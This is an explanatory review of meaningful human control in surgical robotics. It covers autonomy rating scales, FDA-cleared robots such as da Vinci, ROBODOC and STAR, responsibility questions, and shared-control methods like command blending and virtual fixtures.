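# Meaningful Human Control and Human-Machine Cooperation in Surgical Robotics

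## What surgical robots do and why control over them is in question

In robot-assisted surgery, a computer-aided electromechanical device stands between the surgeon and the patient. Surgeons use these devices for many operations, including removing gall bladders, wombs and prostates, usually through a few small incisions. Most of the devices copy the surgeon's hand movements, but some cut bone or deliver radiation according to a plan while a clinician watches. Engineers are also testing robots that can stitch animal tissue without a person operating the controls.

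As a machine does more of the work, it becomes less clear that the surgeon controls it. A surgeon with a stop button may still lack the time or information to use it well. Ethicists and engineers therefore ask for meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. It means that a person has the information, time, competence and power to affect what a machine does, and can answer for the result.

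In *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues (2025) reviewed 66 publications on the ethics of robot-assisted surgery. Their definition of the field covers any computer-aided device with programmable motors that helps to place instruments in the body and takes over some control that surgeons used to hold. It excludes purely mechanical manipulators. It also excludes software that gives guidance but moves nothing, such as navigation programs for keyhole surgery. They were surprised that such an old and common technology had attracted so little ethical debate.

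### Operating through a console

The California company Intuitive makes the da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot. Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026) reports more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, and Intuitive (2026) counted 11,710 installed systems at the end of June 2026.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, describes their usual parts in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a page for patients and clinicians. The surgeon sits at a console. A bedside cart carries three or four jointed arms, which hold the camera and instruments. Another cart holds supporting equipment such as the light source and the pumps for rinsing and suction.

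Surgeons normally operate the da Vinci by teleoperation, moving the instruments with continuous commands from the console. (Older papers call this master-slave control.) The surgeon looks at a magnified three-dimensional picture from the camera inside the patient and holds a controller in each hand. Sensors register how her hands move and turn, and a computer converts the readings into commands for the motors in the robot's arms. The instrument tips, which bend at a small wrist, follow her hands and stop when her hands stop.

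The computer changes the surgeon's movements before they reach the instrument. Motion scaling shrinks them, so the surgeon can do very fine work with large, comfortable gestures. At a setting of three to one, for example, a hand movement of three centimetres moves the instrument's tip by one centimetre. Tremor filtering removes the small, fast shaking that every human hand has. A filter can separate tremor from intended movement largely by speed, since a surgeon steers a needle slowly while a tremor repeats several times a second.

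Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues argue in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (2019) that these corrections take no control away from the surgeon. They are meant only to bring the instrument closer to what she intended, and she has time to see whether they succeed and to react if they do not.

Surgical robots have been weaker at conveying touch. Before Intuitive launched the da Vinci 5 in March 2024, surgeons at a da Vinci console had to judge largely by eye how hard an instrument was pulling on tissue. The newer system can pass some of the tissue's resistance back to the surgeon's hands, and Intuitive has added a gauge that displays the force (Intuitive, 2025). Fierce Biotech's *Intuitive adds real-time force 'speedometer,' instant replays to da Vinci 5 robot* reported that Intuitive had cited studies linking such feedback to gentler surgery, but that nobody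 had yet shown that it improved patients' later recovery or organ function.

Sources differ on whether ordinary teleoperation puts the surgeon's control in question. The FDA calls a device of this kind "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control, and Ficuciello and colleagues see no substantive problem of responsibility in ordinary teleoperation. Some of the authors whom Haltaufderheide and colleagues reviewed are less comfortable calling the device a mere tool. They argue that it changes what the surgeon can perceive and do, because it filters movement and stands between the surgeon and the patient. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a lead article in the journal *Frontiers in Science*, adds that moving from the bedside to a console affects the surgeon's relations with the rest of the team, especially where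 the console is closed.

The surgeon can still be in control despite those changes, because each movement begins with her hand and she sees the result at once. Broken equipment is a more direct threat to control in teleoperation. Most of the reports the FDA receives about surgical robots concern malfunctions such as broken components or faulty images, generally without injury. The agency has also received reports of injuries and deaths, but it warns that a report alone often cannot establish whether the device was the cause.

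### When the robot carries out a step itself

With ROBODOC, a system for hip replacement, the surgeon uses a computer workstation and a CT scan to plan before the operation how the implant will sit. In the operating room, a robotic arm with a high-speed milling tool then cuts the cavity in the thigh bone according to that plan, and people interrupt it only in an emergency. Ficuciello and colleagues cite a comparison of 78 hip replacements, all planned in the same way, in which surgeons prepared some of the bones by hand and others with the robot. In the robot group, no thigh bone fractured during surgery, and the implants fitted better on X-ray.

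The FDA's definition for orthopaedic systems of this type, as reproduced online by the consultancy Innolitics, refers to "robotically controlled end effectors under user supervision" (an end effector is the tool at the end of the arm). The surgeon no longer makes each movement but watches the robot and has to notice when something is wrong.

There are good reasons to let robots do more of an operation themselves. Stitching with teleoperated instruments is difficult without a sense of touch, and surgeons tire. In microsurgery, they may have to join vessels at the limit of what a human hand can do. Ficuciello and colleagues describe a small number of highly trained specialists treating a growing number of patients, many of them old or diabetic. A robot that could join the vessels might let more surgeons offer these operations.

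Bone is easier for robots to operate on than soft tissue because it is rigid, so engineers can measure it precisely and predict where it will be. Soft tissue shifts with breathing and blood flow and deforms when an instrument touches it, so a plan that was right may be wrong a minute later. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* lists experimental robots that operate on soft tissue, along with their tests on pig tissue. These robots have to adjust as they operate, and their supervisor has to judge the adjustments as well as the plan.

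### Three meanings of autonomy

Writers on surgical robots use the word "autonomy" for three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Functional autonomy is a machine's capacity to sense, choose and act towards a set goal without step-by-step commands. Haltaufderheide and colleagues take a similar definition from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who measures it by how far a device can represent its surroundings and decide how to reach a given goal. A robot that locates the edge of a piece of bowel and computes where the next stitch should go has a fair amount of functional autonomy, while a da Vinci in ordinary use has hardly any. The term does not imply that a machine has moral standing.

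Moral autonomy is the capacity to choose one's own ends for reasons and to answer for the choice. According to Ficuciello and colleagues, present and prospective robots do not have this capacity, bear no duties, and cannot sensibly be praised, blamed or punished. A robot can therefore gain functional autonomy without taking over any of the surgeon's duties. If the surgeon ought to have fewer duties, the ones she gives up must go to other people or institutions, such as the engineers, the manufacturer or the hospital.

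Patient autonomy is the right to decide what happens to one's own body, and patients exercise it mainly through informed consent. A patient may well care whether a surgeon or a program is guiding the needle, and whether the surgeon can stop it. Respecting the patient's autonomy can therefore require the surgeon to explain the robot's functional autonomy.

### Responsibility before and after the operation

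Prospective responsibility consists of a person's duties before and during the work. A surgeon's duties include deciding whether to offer a robotic operation at all, knowing the device's particular problems, and being ready to step in when it fails. Retrospective responsibility means answering for harm after it has happened. Haltaufderheide and colleagues report the philosopher Edoardo Datteri's argument that this involves finding someone to blame and someone to compensate the patient, and that these may be different parties.

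Whether a surgeon can fairly be held responsible for harm depends largely on the duties set beforehand. According to Ficuciello and colleagues, she may be responsible for damage by an autonomously working robot if she failed to exercise control properly and more careful control might have averted the harm. If she can show that she did everything her duties required, she has a defence, and attention may turn to other people. If an assessor leaves those duties vague, neither the surgeon's defence nor the patient's complaint has a clear basis.

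A responsibility gap occurs when harm has been done and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. For example, a surgical robot might make a harmful error too quickly for anyone to catch, even though the surgeon is supervising it properly. The manufacturer may have tested the system with reasonable care, but the error came from a learned model and no test revealed it. The hospital may have trained its staff properly. The robot chose the action that caused the harm, but a robot cannot be held responsible.

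Some harms are nobody's fault and still don't create a gap of this kind. Hand-sewn bowel sometimes leaks after competent surgery, and patients and surgeons accept this as a known risk. A robot's error is more troubling because the robot selected the harmful action, and a surgeon who had made the same choice could have been asked to justify it. Most of the writers covered in the review by Haltaufderheide and colleagues hold that it must always be possible to assign responsibility. The simplest way to guarantee that is to hold the surgeon responsible for everything, and *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* still describes her (or in some situations the anaesthetist) as ultimately responsible for the patient's safety. But if her control shrinks while her responsibility stays the same, she may be blamed for things she could not have prevented. *Persisting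 and emerging ethical issues in robot-assisted surgery* (2024), a fact sheet from researchers at three German universities, lists responsibility and control among the questions that more autonomous robots will make harder.

### Four principles from medical ethics

Much of the argument about these robots draws on four general principles:

- **Beneficence:** clinicians should act to promote their patients' wellbeing.
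- **Non-maleficence:** clinicians should avoid harming patients or exposing them to needless risk.
- **Respect for autonomy:** clinicians should enable patients to make their own informed decisions about treatment.
- **Justice:** those who provide and fund care should share out its benefits, burdens and costs fairly.

The principles can conflict. If a robot sews better than most surgeons, beneficence supports using it, even where its supervisor could not always catch a mistake, while non-maleficence supports caution for that same reason. Justice also matters, since only some hospitals can afford the machines. The benefit also needs proof. Haltaufderheide and colleagues cite commentators who found little robust evidence that robot-assisted surgery in general is better than conventional keyhole or open surgery, and others who warn against applying results from one kind of operation to another.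 For example, a robot's success at milling bone is a poor reason to let it sew bowel.

### A robot that stitches bowel

In this invented example, a surgeon has removed a diseased piece of bowel and must join the two remaining ends, an operation called an anastomosis. Stitches that are too far apart can let the contents of the bowel leak into the abdomen and cause a dangerous infection, while stitches that are too tight can deprive the tissue of blood.

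A robot scans the two ends of tissue to be joined and proposes a position and order for the stitches. The surgeon reviews the plan on a screen, approves it, and takes her hands off the controls. The robot begins to sew. After several stitches, the tissue moves, so the next planned position is slightly different from the one shown on the screen. The robot computes a correction and continues. The surgeon can stop it at any moment.

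Whether the surgeon is in control here depends on details that the description leaves out. She may see the tissue shift clearly on her screen, or an instrument may hide it. She may have ten seconds before the next stitch or less than one. If she stops the robot with the needle halfway through the bowel wall, somebody has to finish or withdraw that stitch, and she may not have sewn a bowel by hand for years. She also approved a plan for tissue in one position, and it is unclear whether her approval covers the robot's correction.

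### What an assessor has to ask

Anyone judging a system like this one must answer seven questions, which are best answered in order because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. Nobody can say what the surgeon should watch for without knowing what the robot does, and it would be unfair to blame her for neglecting a duty that no surgeon could have carried out.

1. How much does the robot do on its own, in this task and on this kind of tissue?
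2. How do the surgeon and the robot share the work, and when does control pass from one to the other?
3. What conditions must the surgeon's control meet before it counts as meaningful?
4. What duties does the surgeon have as a result, before the robot starts and while it works?
5. Can surgeons in fact carry out those duties, with the screen, the training and the seconds available to them?
6. What should the patient know before consenting, and who answers if the join leaks?
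7. Supposing that the surgeon does have control, do she and the robot also work together well?

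## Rating how much a surgical robot does on its own

How much a surgical robot does on its own is usually rated on a scale from 0 to 5. Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed the scale in *Medical robotics* (2017). Road vehicles already had official levels of automation, and they wanted something similar for medical robots, among which they counted powered artificial limbs. Later writers have adapted the scale in ways that do not always agree, so the same kind of robot can be rated Level 2 in one article and Level 4 in another.

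### The six levels

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example from Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Follows commands | Makes every movement | A teleoperated robot, with or without motion scaling |
| 1: robot assistance | Guides or resists a movement | Controls the instrument continuously | A robot with virtual fixtures, which are software limits or guides on the surgeon's movement |
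| 2: task autonomy | Carries out one task | Chooses and starts the task, watches, and steps in if necessary | The surgeon shows where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews it |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Generates plans and carries one out | Selects or approves a plan | An artificial leg that senses what its wearer wants and adjusts itself |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions and operates | Supervises, as a senior surgeon supervises a trainee | A "robotic resident" (imagined) |
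| 5: full autonomy | Performs the entire operation | Nothing | A "robotic surgeon", which they call science fiction |

At Level 1, the surgeon steers the instrument continuously, even if the robot resists some of her movements. At Level 2, she no longer steers but can start and interrupt the task, which Yang and colleagues call discrete control. When the task is suturing, she also tells the robot where to sew. A Level 3 robot works out where to sew, and the surgeon approves the plan.

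Level 4 is harder to identify because Yang and colleagues define it by the robot's ability to make medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, but do not define a medical decision. The spacing of stitches in a piece of bowel might count as one, since it affects whether the join leaks, or it might equally count as a technical detail.

The grade could also affect how a robot reaches the market. The FDA clears most surgical robots through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Yang and colleagues expect that some future robots may instead need premarket approval, the strictest route. They cite a survey of device companies that put the average cost of reaching the market at about $31 million through 510(k) and $94 million through premarket approval. They also argue that a Level 5 robot, and possibly a Level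 4 one, would be practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. As one option, they suggest that the FDA could certify the robot's design and the medical profession could license the robot, as it licenses human surgeons.

### A scale with four categories

In *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, Yip and Das (2017) use four categories. In direct control, the surgeon makes all the movements, by hand or by teleoperation. In shared control, surgeon and robot influence the same movement at the same time. In supervised autonomy, the surgeon gives high-level commands and watches the robot carry them out. In full autonomy, the robot plans and performs the whole operation. They classify the da Vinci as direct control, ROBODOC as supervised autonomy, and no existing system as full autonomy.

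Supervised autonomy includes both robots that follow the surgeon's plan and robots that write the plan, so an assessor cannot use it to tell Level 2 from Level 3.

Yip and Das distinguish what a robot can do from what people allow it to do. The da Vinci can move autonomously, but when they wrote, it was not approved to do so in patients. With the Mako, an orthopaedic robot, the surgeon moves a cutting tool within a boundary that the robot enforces. Yip and Das see little technical reason for her to hold the tool. They attribute the arrangement mainly to the FDA's approval process and to how much of the operation seemed safe to hand over to a computer. It therefore makes sense to rate a robot in the mode the hospital will use, and to rate it again if a software update or a new approval changes that mode.

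### Asking who does what

Both scales squeeze several facts into one grade. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, has published a method that keeps the facts apart. Its technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1, IEC (2017), divides a task into four functions:

- generating options, or working out possible ways to reach the goal
- selecting one of those options
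- executing it
- monitoring how it goes.

A person, a machine, or both together can perform each function. An automated defibrillator shows why it helps to consider the functions separately. The machine reads the heart's rhythm and decides whether to give a shock, but in many models a bystander has to press the button. An assessor who looked only at who acts would badly underrate the machine's autonomy.

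The IEC report contains three methods for turning the answers into a grade: descriptive, binary and weighted. Chinzei (2019) points out in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* that the report gives no way to convert a grade from one method to another. Chinzei led the international group that drafted a separate safety standard for surgical robots. That standard contained no requirements specific to autonomy because the field still had too little experience with it.

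*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* treats a later version of the 0-to-5 scale as a simplification of these four functions and presents it as a way to assess the general stage of development of surgical robots. The four separate answers are more useful for judging control, because they show where a surgeon can influence the outcome.

### How many robots are at each level

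In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), Lee, Baker and colleagues rated every surgical robot they could find in the FDA's records from 2015 to December 2023. They screened 37,981 records and identified 49 robots: 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none at Level 4 or 5.

They adjusted the levels before counting, which affected the result. They redefined Level 0 as surgery without any robotic equipment, which moved teleoperated robots like the da Vinci up to Level 1. This difference in definitions explains why *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and De Momi, 2021) puts most commercial robots at Level 0, even though it doesn't disagree about what the robots do.

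Lee and colleagues also distinguished Levels 2 and 3 more clearly. A Level 2 robot performs preprogrammed actions and relies on the surgeon for the information they require, while a Level 3 robot extracts that information itself, for example from a patient's scans, and proposes strategies that the surgeon can choose from or revise. At Level 4, the robot picks the best plan and asks for approval, and it must be able to finish the operation even if the surgeon never intervenes.

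These are the seven robots that they placed above Level 1:

| Robot | Level | What it does on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Senhance | 2 | Moves the camera and identifies anatomy in keyhole surgery |
| CorPath GRX | 2 | Makes set movements that help to steer instruments through blood vessels |
| AquaBeam | 2 | Removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following a treatment map |
| TMINI | 2 | Corrects for movements of the surgeon's hand as she holds a bone tool |
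| iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 | 3 | Proposes where to take samples from the prostate and positions the needle guide |
| TSolution One | 3 | Designs a plan for the patient's bone and mills it |
| ARTAS iX | 3 | Tracks hair follicles and harvests them for transplant |

The FDA documents for the more autonomous robots were more likely to include clinical test data. All three Level 3 robots and three of the four Level 2 robots had such data, compared with 13 of the 42 at Level 1. Autonomy had not risen quickly, however. Of the 34 robots new since 2015, only one was at Level 3, and the FDA had cleared it in 2015.

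The count covers robot models rather than operations. Surgeons perform millions of da Vinci procedures a year, so the share of robotic operations at Level 1 is probably well above 86%. The count also covers only the United States and leaves out radiotherapy robots because they make no incision.

*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a later review, still uses this count to describe the market. Some dental robots now work at Level 2. According to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, some current systems can drill the jaw or place an implant by themselves under a clinician's supervision. The most active of them also move the drill into the mouth once the clinician has defined its path.

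### ROBODOC and CyberKnife

Yip and Das describe how ROBODOC, the bone-milling robot now called TSolution One, works in knee replacement. Surgeons fix titanium pins in the patient's leg before taking a CT scan. The pins show up in the scan and stay in place for the operation, so the robot can use them to match the plan to the bone. Software generates the cutting movements, the surgeon checks them, and the robot cuts while she supervises. In clinical trials, the robot left a smoother surface than surgeons did by hand, and the cavity was closer to the plan. Like the comparison of 78 hip replacements, these trials are stronger evidence of accurate cutting than of patients walking better afterwards.

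Experts disagree about this robot's level. Ficuciello and colleagues put ROBODOC at Level 2, and Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at Level 3. *Surgery 4.0*, an article on the operating room of the future, calls autonomous bone milling "a level-4 action".

The four functions explain most of the disagreement, which is about who generates the plan. Everyone agrees that the robot executes the cut and the surgeon approves the plan. In the hip system, the surgeon decides where the implant will sit and the software turns that decision into cutting movements, so Level 2 seems right. If the software proposes a plan tailored to the patient, as Lee and colleagues describe for TSolution One, the robot is at Level 3. Level 4 is hard to justify under Yang and colleagues' definition, because the robot makes no medical decisions. The same article also gives Level 4 to laser eye surgery, in which the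 surgeon sets the parameters and the laser then runs a programmed sequence. Its ratings seem to depend on how independently the machine executes the work, and little on who planned it.

CyberKnife treats tumours with beams of radiation from many directions. A clinician marks the tumour and the surrounding regions on a scan, and software calculates a set of beams that concentrates the dose on the target. The clinician adjusts this plan before treatment. The patient is not clamped in place, so the robot has to follow the tumour as it moves. It takes X-ray images at intervals, tracks markers on a tight vest to measure breathing, and uses the relation between the two to keep updating its estimate of where the tumour is. Yip and Das note that CyberKnife's method of aiming gives a more even dose to tumours with irregular shapes.

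On Yang and colleagues' scale, this is a Level 3 system because the software generates the plan and a person approves it. The system also corrects its aim during treatment without anyone approving each correction. It is a surgical robot only under some definitions. Chinzei explains that it falls outside the surgical-robot safety standard because it delivers energy from outside the body and puts no instrument into the patient.

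### Robots that sew and cut soft tissue

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitches bowel together. Ficuciello and colleagues describe it as a medical robot arm with a motorised suturing tool. Before it starts, someone has to place fluorescent markers in the bowel. A near-infrared camera tracks the markers while a second camera records the scene in three dimensions. The software fits a line through the markers, spaces the stitches along it, and adjusts the plan as the tissue moves and changes shape. A force sensor lets the robot limit the tension on the thread. The surgeon supervises and can adjust the position of a stitch.

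Researchers have tested STAR on dead tissue and on live tissue in an anaesthetised pig. In the animal tests, its joins scored better on several measures than those of expert surgeons using either ordinary keyhole instruments or a robot already in clinical use. The result is striking but applies to a narrow task. STAR needed the markers, could not handle tissue itself, and was too large for microsurgery. A better join in a pig also does not establish that fewer patients would suffer leaks.

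Ficuciello and colleagues put STAR at Level 2, and Yang and colleagues cite it as their example of that level. But Yang and colleagues describe the surgeon as indicating where the stitches should go. When the software plans the stitches itself and the surgeon only approves or adjusts them, STAR better fits their definition of Level 3.

The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H), which Kim and colleagues presented in 2025, is designed for a longer sequence of steps. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* lists it as an example of autonomous surgery, tested on gallbladder removal in pig tissue outside the body. Such tissue does not bleed or breathe, and there is no animal to harm. These experiments can show that a robot recognises anatomy and performs steps in the right order, but not that it would cope if it cut an artery. The same article lists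 Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, a newer project on how surgical robots learn, which uses a tabletop suture pad and the same kind of pig tissue.

None of these systems has been used on patients, and the wider field is at a similar stage. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites a review of artificial intelligence used during robotic operations, in which most of the work was done in simulations or on dead tissue, and a few experiments used live pigs. There were no human trials of reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of how surgeons work with robots, accepts that experimental systems have joined sections of bowel under supervision, but argues that this does not show they could manage an operation or a patient.

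### Rating the bowel-suturing robot

The hypothetical robot in the bowel-suturing case resembles STAR, and the four functions work well for rating it. The surgeon has already decided to join the bowel and to use the robot. The remaining work has three parts, and she and the robot divide each one differently.

| Part of the work | Generates | Selects | Executes | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewing the planned stitches | Robot | Surgeon, by approving the plan | Robot | Robot and surgeon |
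| Correcting a stitch after the tissue moves | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot, and the surgeon if she can see the change |
| Finishing the join after she stops the robot | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |

The robot is at Level 3 on Yang and colleagues' scale because it generates a plan and the surgeon approves it. Its level on Lee and colleagues' scale is less certain. It offers one plan instead of several and makes small changes by itself as it works, both of which fit their description of Level 4. But a Level 4 robot must also be able to complete the work without help, so this one belongs at Level 3 if it would stop and wait for the surgeon whenever its camera lost sight of the tissue.

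The second row of the table deserves the most attention. During a correction, the robot performs all four functions, and the surgeon's only role is to notice the change and stop the robot if she objects. A half-millimetre correction may be harmless and well within what she thought she was approving, but a five-millimetre correction could put a stitch into tissue with a poor blood supply. The overall grade is Level 3 in both cases, so an assessor needs to know how large a correction the robot can make before it needs the surgeon's approval again.

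### How ratings go wrong

The most common mistake is to use one grade for everything a system does. Lee and colleagues rated each robot by its highest capability, which is a reasonable way to survey the market but a poor guide to how much a robot does on its own in a particular operation. For example, they put Senhance at Level 2 and list automatic camera control among its features, but a robot that moves the camera by itself does not necessarily cut by itself. Yip and Das list another robot, EndoBot, under direct control, shared control and supervised autonomy, depending on how the surgeon uses it.

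Readers can also lose track of which tasks earned a robot its level. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* repeats the finding that 6% of FDA-cleared robots are at Level 3 and describes them as able to suture or manipulate tissue autonomously, but the three robots behind that figure mill bone, guide prostate biopsies and harvest hair. Someone who read only that article would think that autonomous suturing was already in clinical use.

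Several papers have proposed more detailed ratings to prevent this. *Advancements and challenges in autonomous endovascular interventional robotics* has a scheme for robots that work inside blood vessels, with separate entries for sensing, control and execution. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can sense, plan or do; what the software can recommend; how far the work can proceed without human input; and who sets goals, can override the system and remains accountable. The last item goes beyond autonomy, and an assessor should probably keep it separate, because a hospital can change who is accountable without changing the robot.

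Relying on the maker's description is also risky. Lee and colleagues used manufacturers' websites as well as FDA documents, and a single researcher reviewed the records. Their table quotes vague phrases such as "augmented intelligence". They found three robots whose makers advertised machine learning that did not appear in the FDA summaries. They did not establish why, but a company has reasons to present its robot as advanced to customers and as similar to older devices to a regulator looking for equivalence. A rating can depend heavily on the description. They put TMINI at Level 2, but the surgeon holds the tool while it corrects for her hand, which sounds more like assistance at Level 1. Watching the robot work or reading its technical documents would be a better basis for a rating than a product page.

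Finally, the levels rank robots by autonomy but don't measure how much autonomy each one has. The 49 robots have an average level of 1.2, but this average is meaningless because nobody has shown that the step from Level 1 to Level 2 is the same size as the step from Level 2 to Level 3. The surgeon takes her hands off the instrument in the first step and hands over the planning in the second, and which change matters more depends on the operation.

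Two robots with the same grade may also do very different work, as Ficuciello and colleagues point out about ROBODOC and STAR. They put both at the same level, although ROBODOC mills rigid bone in routine practice and STAR is a research system for soft tissue that keeps moving. A higher grade also does not always mean more danger, which Chinzei describes as one of the most important messages of the IEC report. A patient may lose some hair if ARTAS iX, which is at Level 3, makes a mistake, whereas a surgeon using a da Vinci, which has no autonomy on Yang and colleagues' scale, can cut a major blood vessel. Chinzei adds that autonomy does not introduce a new hazard but can create new ways for a hazardous situation to arise, for example when operators lose track of what the machine is doing.

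## Describing how surgeon and robot share the work

A surgeon and a robot can share an operation in many ways that fall between the surgeon making every movement and the robot making them all. People often describe these as points on a continuum. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* (Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante, 2026), for example, describes the existing classifications of surgical robots as a continuum from direct human control to increasing decision-making by the robot.

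Giving the robot a slightly larger share of the work slightly reduces the surgeon's control in some arrangements, but in others the effect is very different. The difference is easiest to see when surgeon and robot share control of a single movement, because engineers have a simple formula for this case.

### Blending two commands

The formula mixes two velocities:

v = a · v(surgeon) + (1 − a) · v(robot)

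Here v is the velocity of the instrument's tip, v(surgeon) is the velocity the surgeon commands, v(robot) is the velocity the robot's software computes, and a is the surgeon's share of control. At a = 1 the surgeon is teleoperating the instrument, and at a = 0 the robot alone determines the movement.

Suppose the surgeon is moving the tip at 10 mm/s towards a blood vessel that she hasn't noticed. The software has located the vessel and commands a speed of 0. If a = 0.3, the tip moves at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3 mm/s. If the vessel is 6 mm away, the tip reaches it after 2 seconds instead of 0.6. The surgeon has more time to notice her mistake, but the tip will still hit the vessel if she carries on.

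Blending two safe commands can also produce an unsafe movement that neither side commanded. If the surgeon steers to the left of the vessel, the robot steers equally far to the right, and a = 0.5, the sideways movements cancel and the instrument goes straight ahead into the vessel.

According to *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), designers of assistive wheelchairs widely adopted this kind of blending, and it became a de facto standard in other shared-control work. Many papers use the letter for the robot's share instead of the human's, so readers need to convert those figures before comparing them.

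Choosing the value of a is harder than applying the formula. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) notes that the right value depends on factors including the task, the user's skill and intentions, and the robot's uncertainty. A common solution is to increase the robot's share as it becomes more confident about what the user is trying to do. The system in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) does this but caps the robot's share at 0.8, so that the human always keeps some influence.

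Blending is useful in surgical training, where the two commands come from a trainee and a teacher. In *Share control of surgery robot master manipulator guiding tool* (2019), Fracczak, Szaniewski and Podsedkowski consider it risky in a real operation because the surgical team sets the weights beforehand and cannot change them once the procedure has started. If an artery is damaged, the surgeon has to correct the instrument's path and cancel the robot's contribution with the same hand movement. For example, if the robot is wrongly driving the tip at 10 mm/s and the surgeon's weight is a = 0.3, the tip keeps moving at 7 mm/s when she holds her hand still. To stop it, she has to command about 23 mm/s in the opposite direction.

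### Guides and barriers

Virtual fixtures, the software limits and guides mentioned under Level 1, are the main alternative to blending. A guidance fixture steers the instrument towards a planned path. A forbidden-region fixture keeps the instrument out of an area such as the space around a nerve. The boundary that the Mako enforces around the bone is a forbidden-region fixture. *A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics* compares fixtures to "virtual rails" and lists applications in bone drilling, eye microsurgery and steering catheters through blood vessels.

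*A Force-Feedback Methodology for Teleoperated Suturing Task in Robotic-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* describes two ways a controller can respond when the surgeon strays toward a restricted region. It can push back against her hand through the console, or it can cancel the command. She can override the push if the force is weak enough. In *Haptic-Based Manipulation Scheme of Magnetic Nanoparticles in a Multi-Branch Blood Vessel*, the device could exert less than 3.3 newtons, so the user could overpower it and go through the barrier. Pushing harder has no effect when the controller cancels the command, so the surgeon needs a quick way to switch off that kind of barrier if bleeding starts behind it.

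A single value of a cannot describe a fixture. At the edge of a barrier that cancels commands, the surgeon has complete control over movement along the edge or away from it and none over movement into the forbidden region. In the example of the unnoticed vessel, such a barrier would have stopped the tip completely without slowing her anywhere else.

*Microsurgery Robots* reports that fixtures reduced positioning errors and the force on tissue in experiments on following veins and peeling membranes inside the eye. These benefits depend on the fixture being in the right place. In *Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools*, an operator drew a boundary during a mock operation on an artificial knee by tracing it with a scalpel that the system tracked. This was quick and needed no scan, but the software stored the boundary as a position in the robot's workspace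 without matching it to the anatomy, so the boundary would not move with the tissue. That may be acceptable for a clamped bone, but it would be a serious weakness in bowel surgery.

The Steady Hand robot, developed at Johns Hopkins University for very fine work such as retinal surgery, needs no map of the anatomy. As Yip and Das describe it, the surgeon controls every movement of the instrument, and the robot corrects for tremor by resisting with a force proportional to the force it senses at the tip.

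Fracczak and colleagues designed a guide for Robin Heart, a Polish heart-surgery robot, that helps the surgeon to follow a stored path while sewing or tying a knot. The software first calculates a force F from how far the instrument's position and velocity differ from those on the path. It then removes the part of F that points along the path:

F(hand) = F − (F · n)n

where n is the direction of the planned movement. The remaining force can push the surgeon's hand sideways towards the path but cannot push it forwards. If she stops moving, the instrument stops too. She sets the maximum force before the operation (it was 7 newtons in the experiments, roughly the weight of a 700-gram object), and she can turn the guide off at any time.

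In this design, the instrument always follows the surgeon's hand, so a = 1. The robot still influences the operation by influencing her hand. The blending formula starts with the surgeon's command, so it cannot represent the robot's influence on that command.

Guides like this can improve performance on simple tasks. Varga, Fritz and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation*, asked 20 volunteers to move a ring along a bent wire without touching it, using a simulated da Vinci arm. With no guidance, they touched the wire 32 times on average and took 96 seconds. With a force that grew steadily to a maximum of 1.2 newtons as the ring moved off course, they touched it 21 times and took 75 seconds. A more elaborate guide, which pushed gently near the wire and increasingly hard further away, produced smaller improvements that could have been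 due to chance.

The volunteers also tended to feel more in control with the guides, but this difference, too, could have been due to chance. They worked from a flat screen that showed no depth, which probably made the guides more useful than they would be at a surgical console. Following a wire is also far simpler than operating on a patient.

### Handing over a whole task

A surgeon and a robot can also share the work by taking turns. A surgeon using ROBODOC lets the robot cut the bone, and a clinician using CyberKnife lets the robot deliver the radiation. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) treats this switching as a special case of blending, in which the blending parameter *a* jumps between the two ends of its range.

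The tasks that surgeon and robot share can be much smaller than milling a bone. Yip and Das explain that engineers divide operations into tasks such as suturing, and those tasks into basic motions called surgemes. Fracczak and colleagues describe an experimental system that switches control within a single stitch. The surgeon pushes the needle through the tissue with one instrument. The robot works out where the needle went in, moves a second instrument to find the needle, and tries to grasp it. The surgeon then takes control of that instrument. Fracczak and colleagues warn that this could go wrong if the surgeon needed to correct the stitch just as the robot reached for the needle.

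Another system moves smoothly from teleoperation to autonomous operation, after which the instrument follows a predefined path at a predefined speed. The surgeon might feel no jolt during the switch, even though she no longer decides where the instrument goes.

It is also unclear that gradual sharing works better for the user than switching. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared the two for people steering a telepresence robot, a mobile robot that lets someone look around a distant place. In one condition, the robot drove itself until the user pressed a button to take over, and in the other it blended its commands with the user's. The outcomes were similar, though steering a telepresence robot is very different from surgery.

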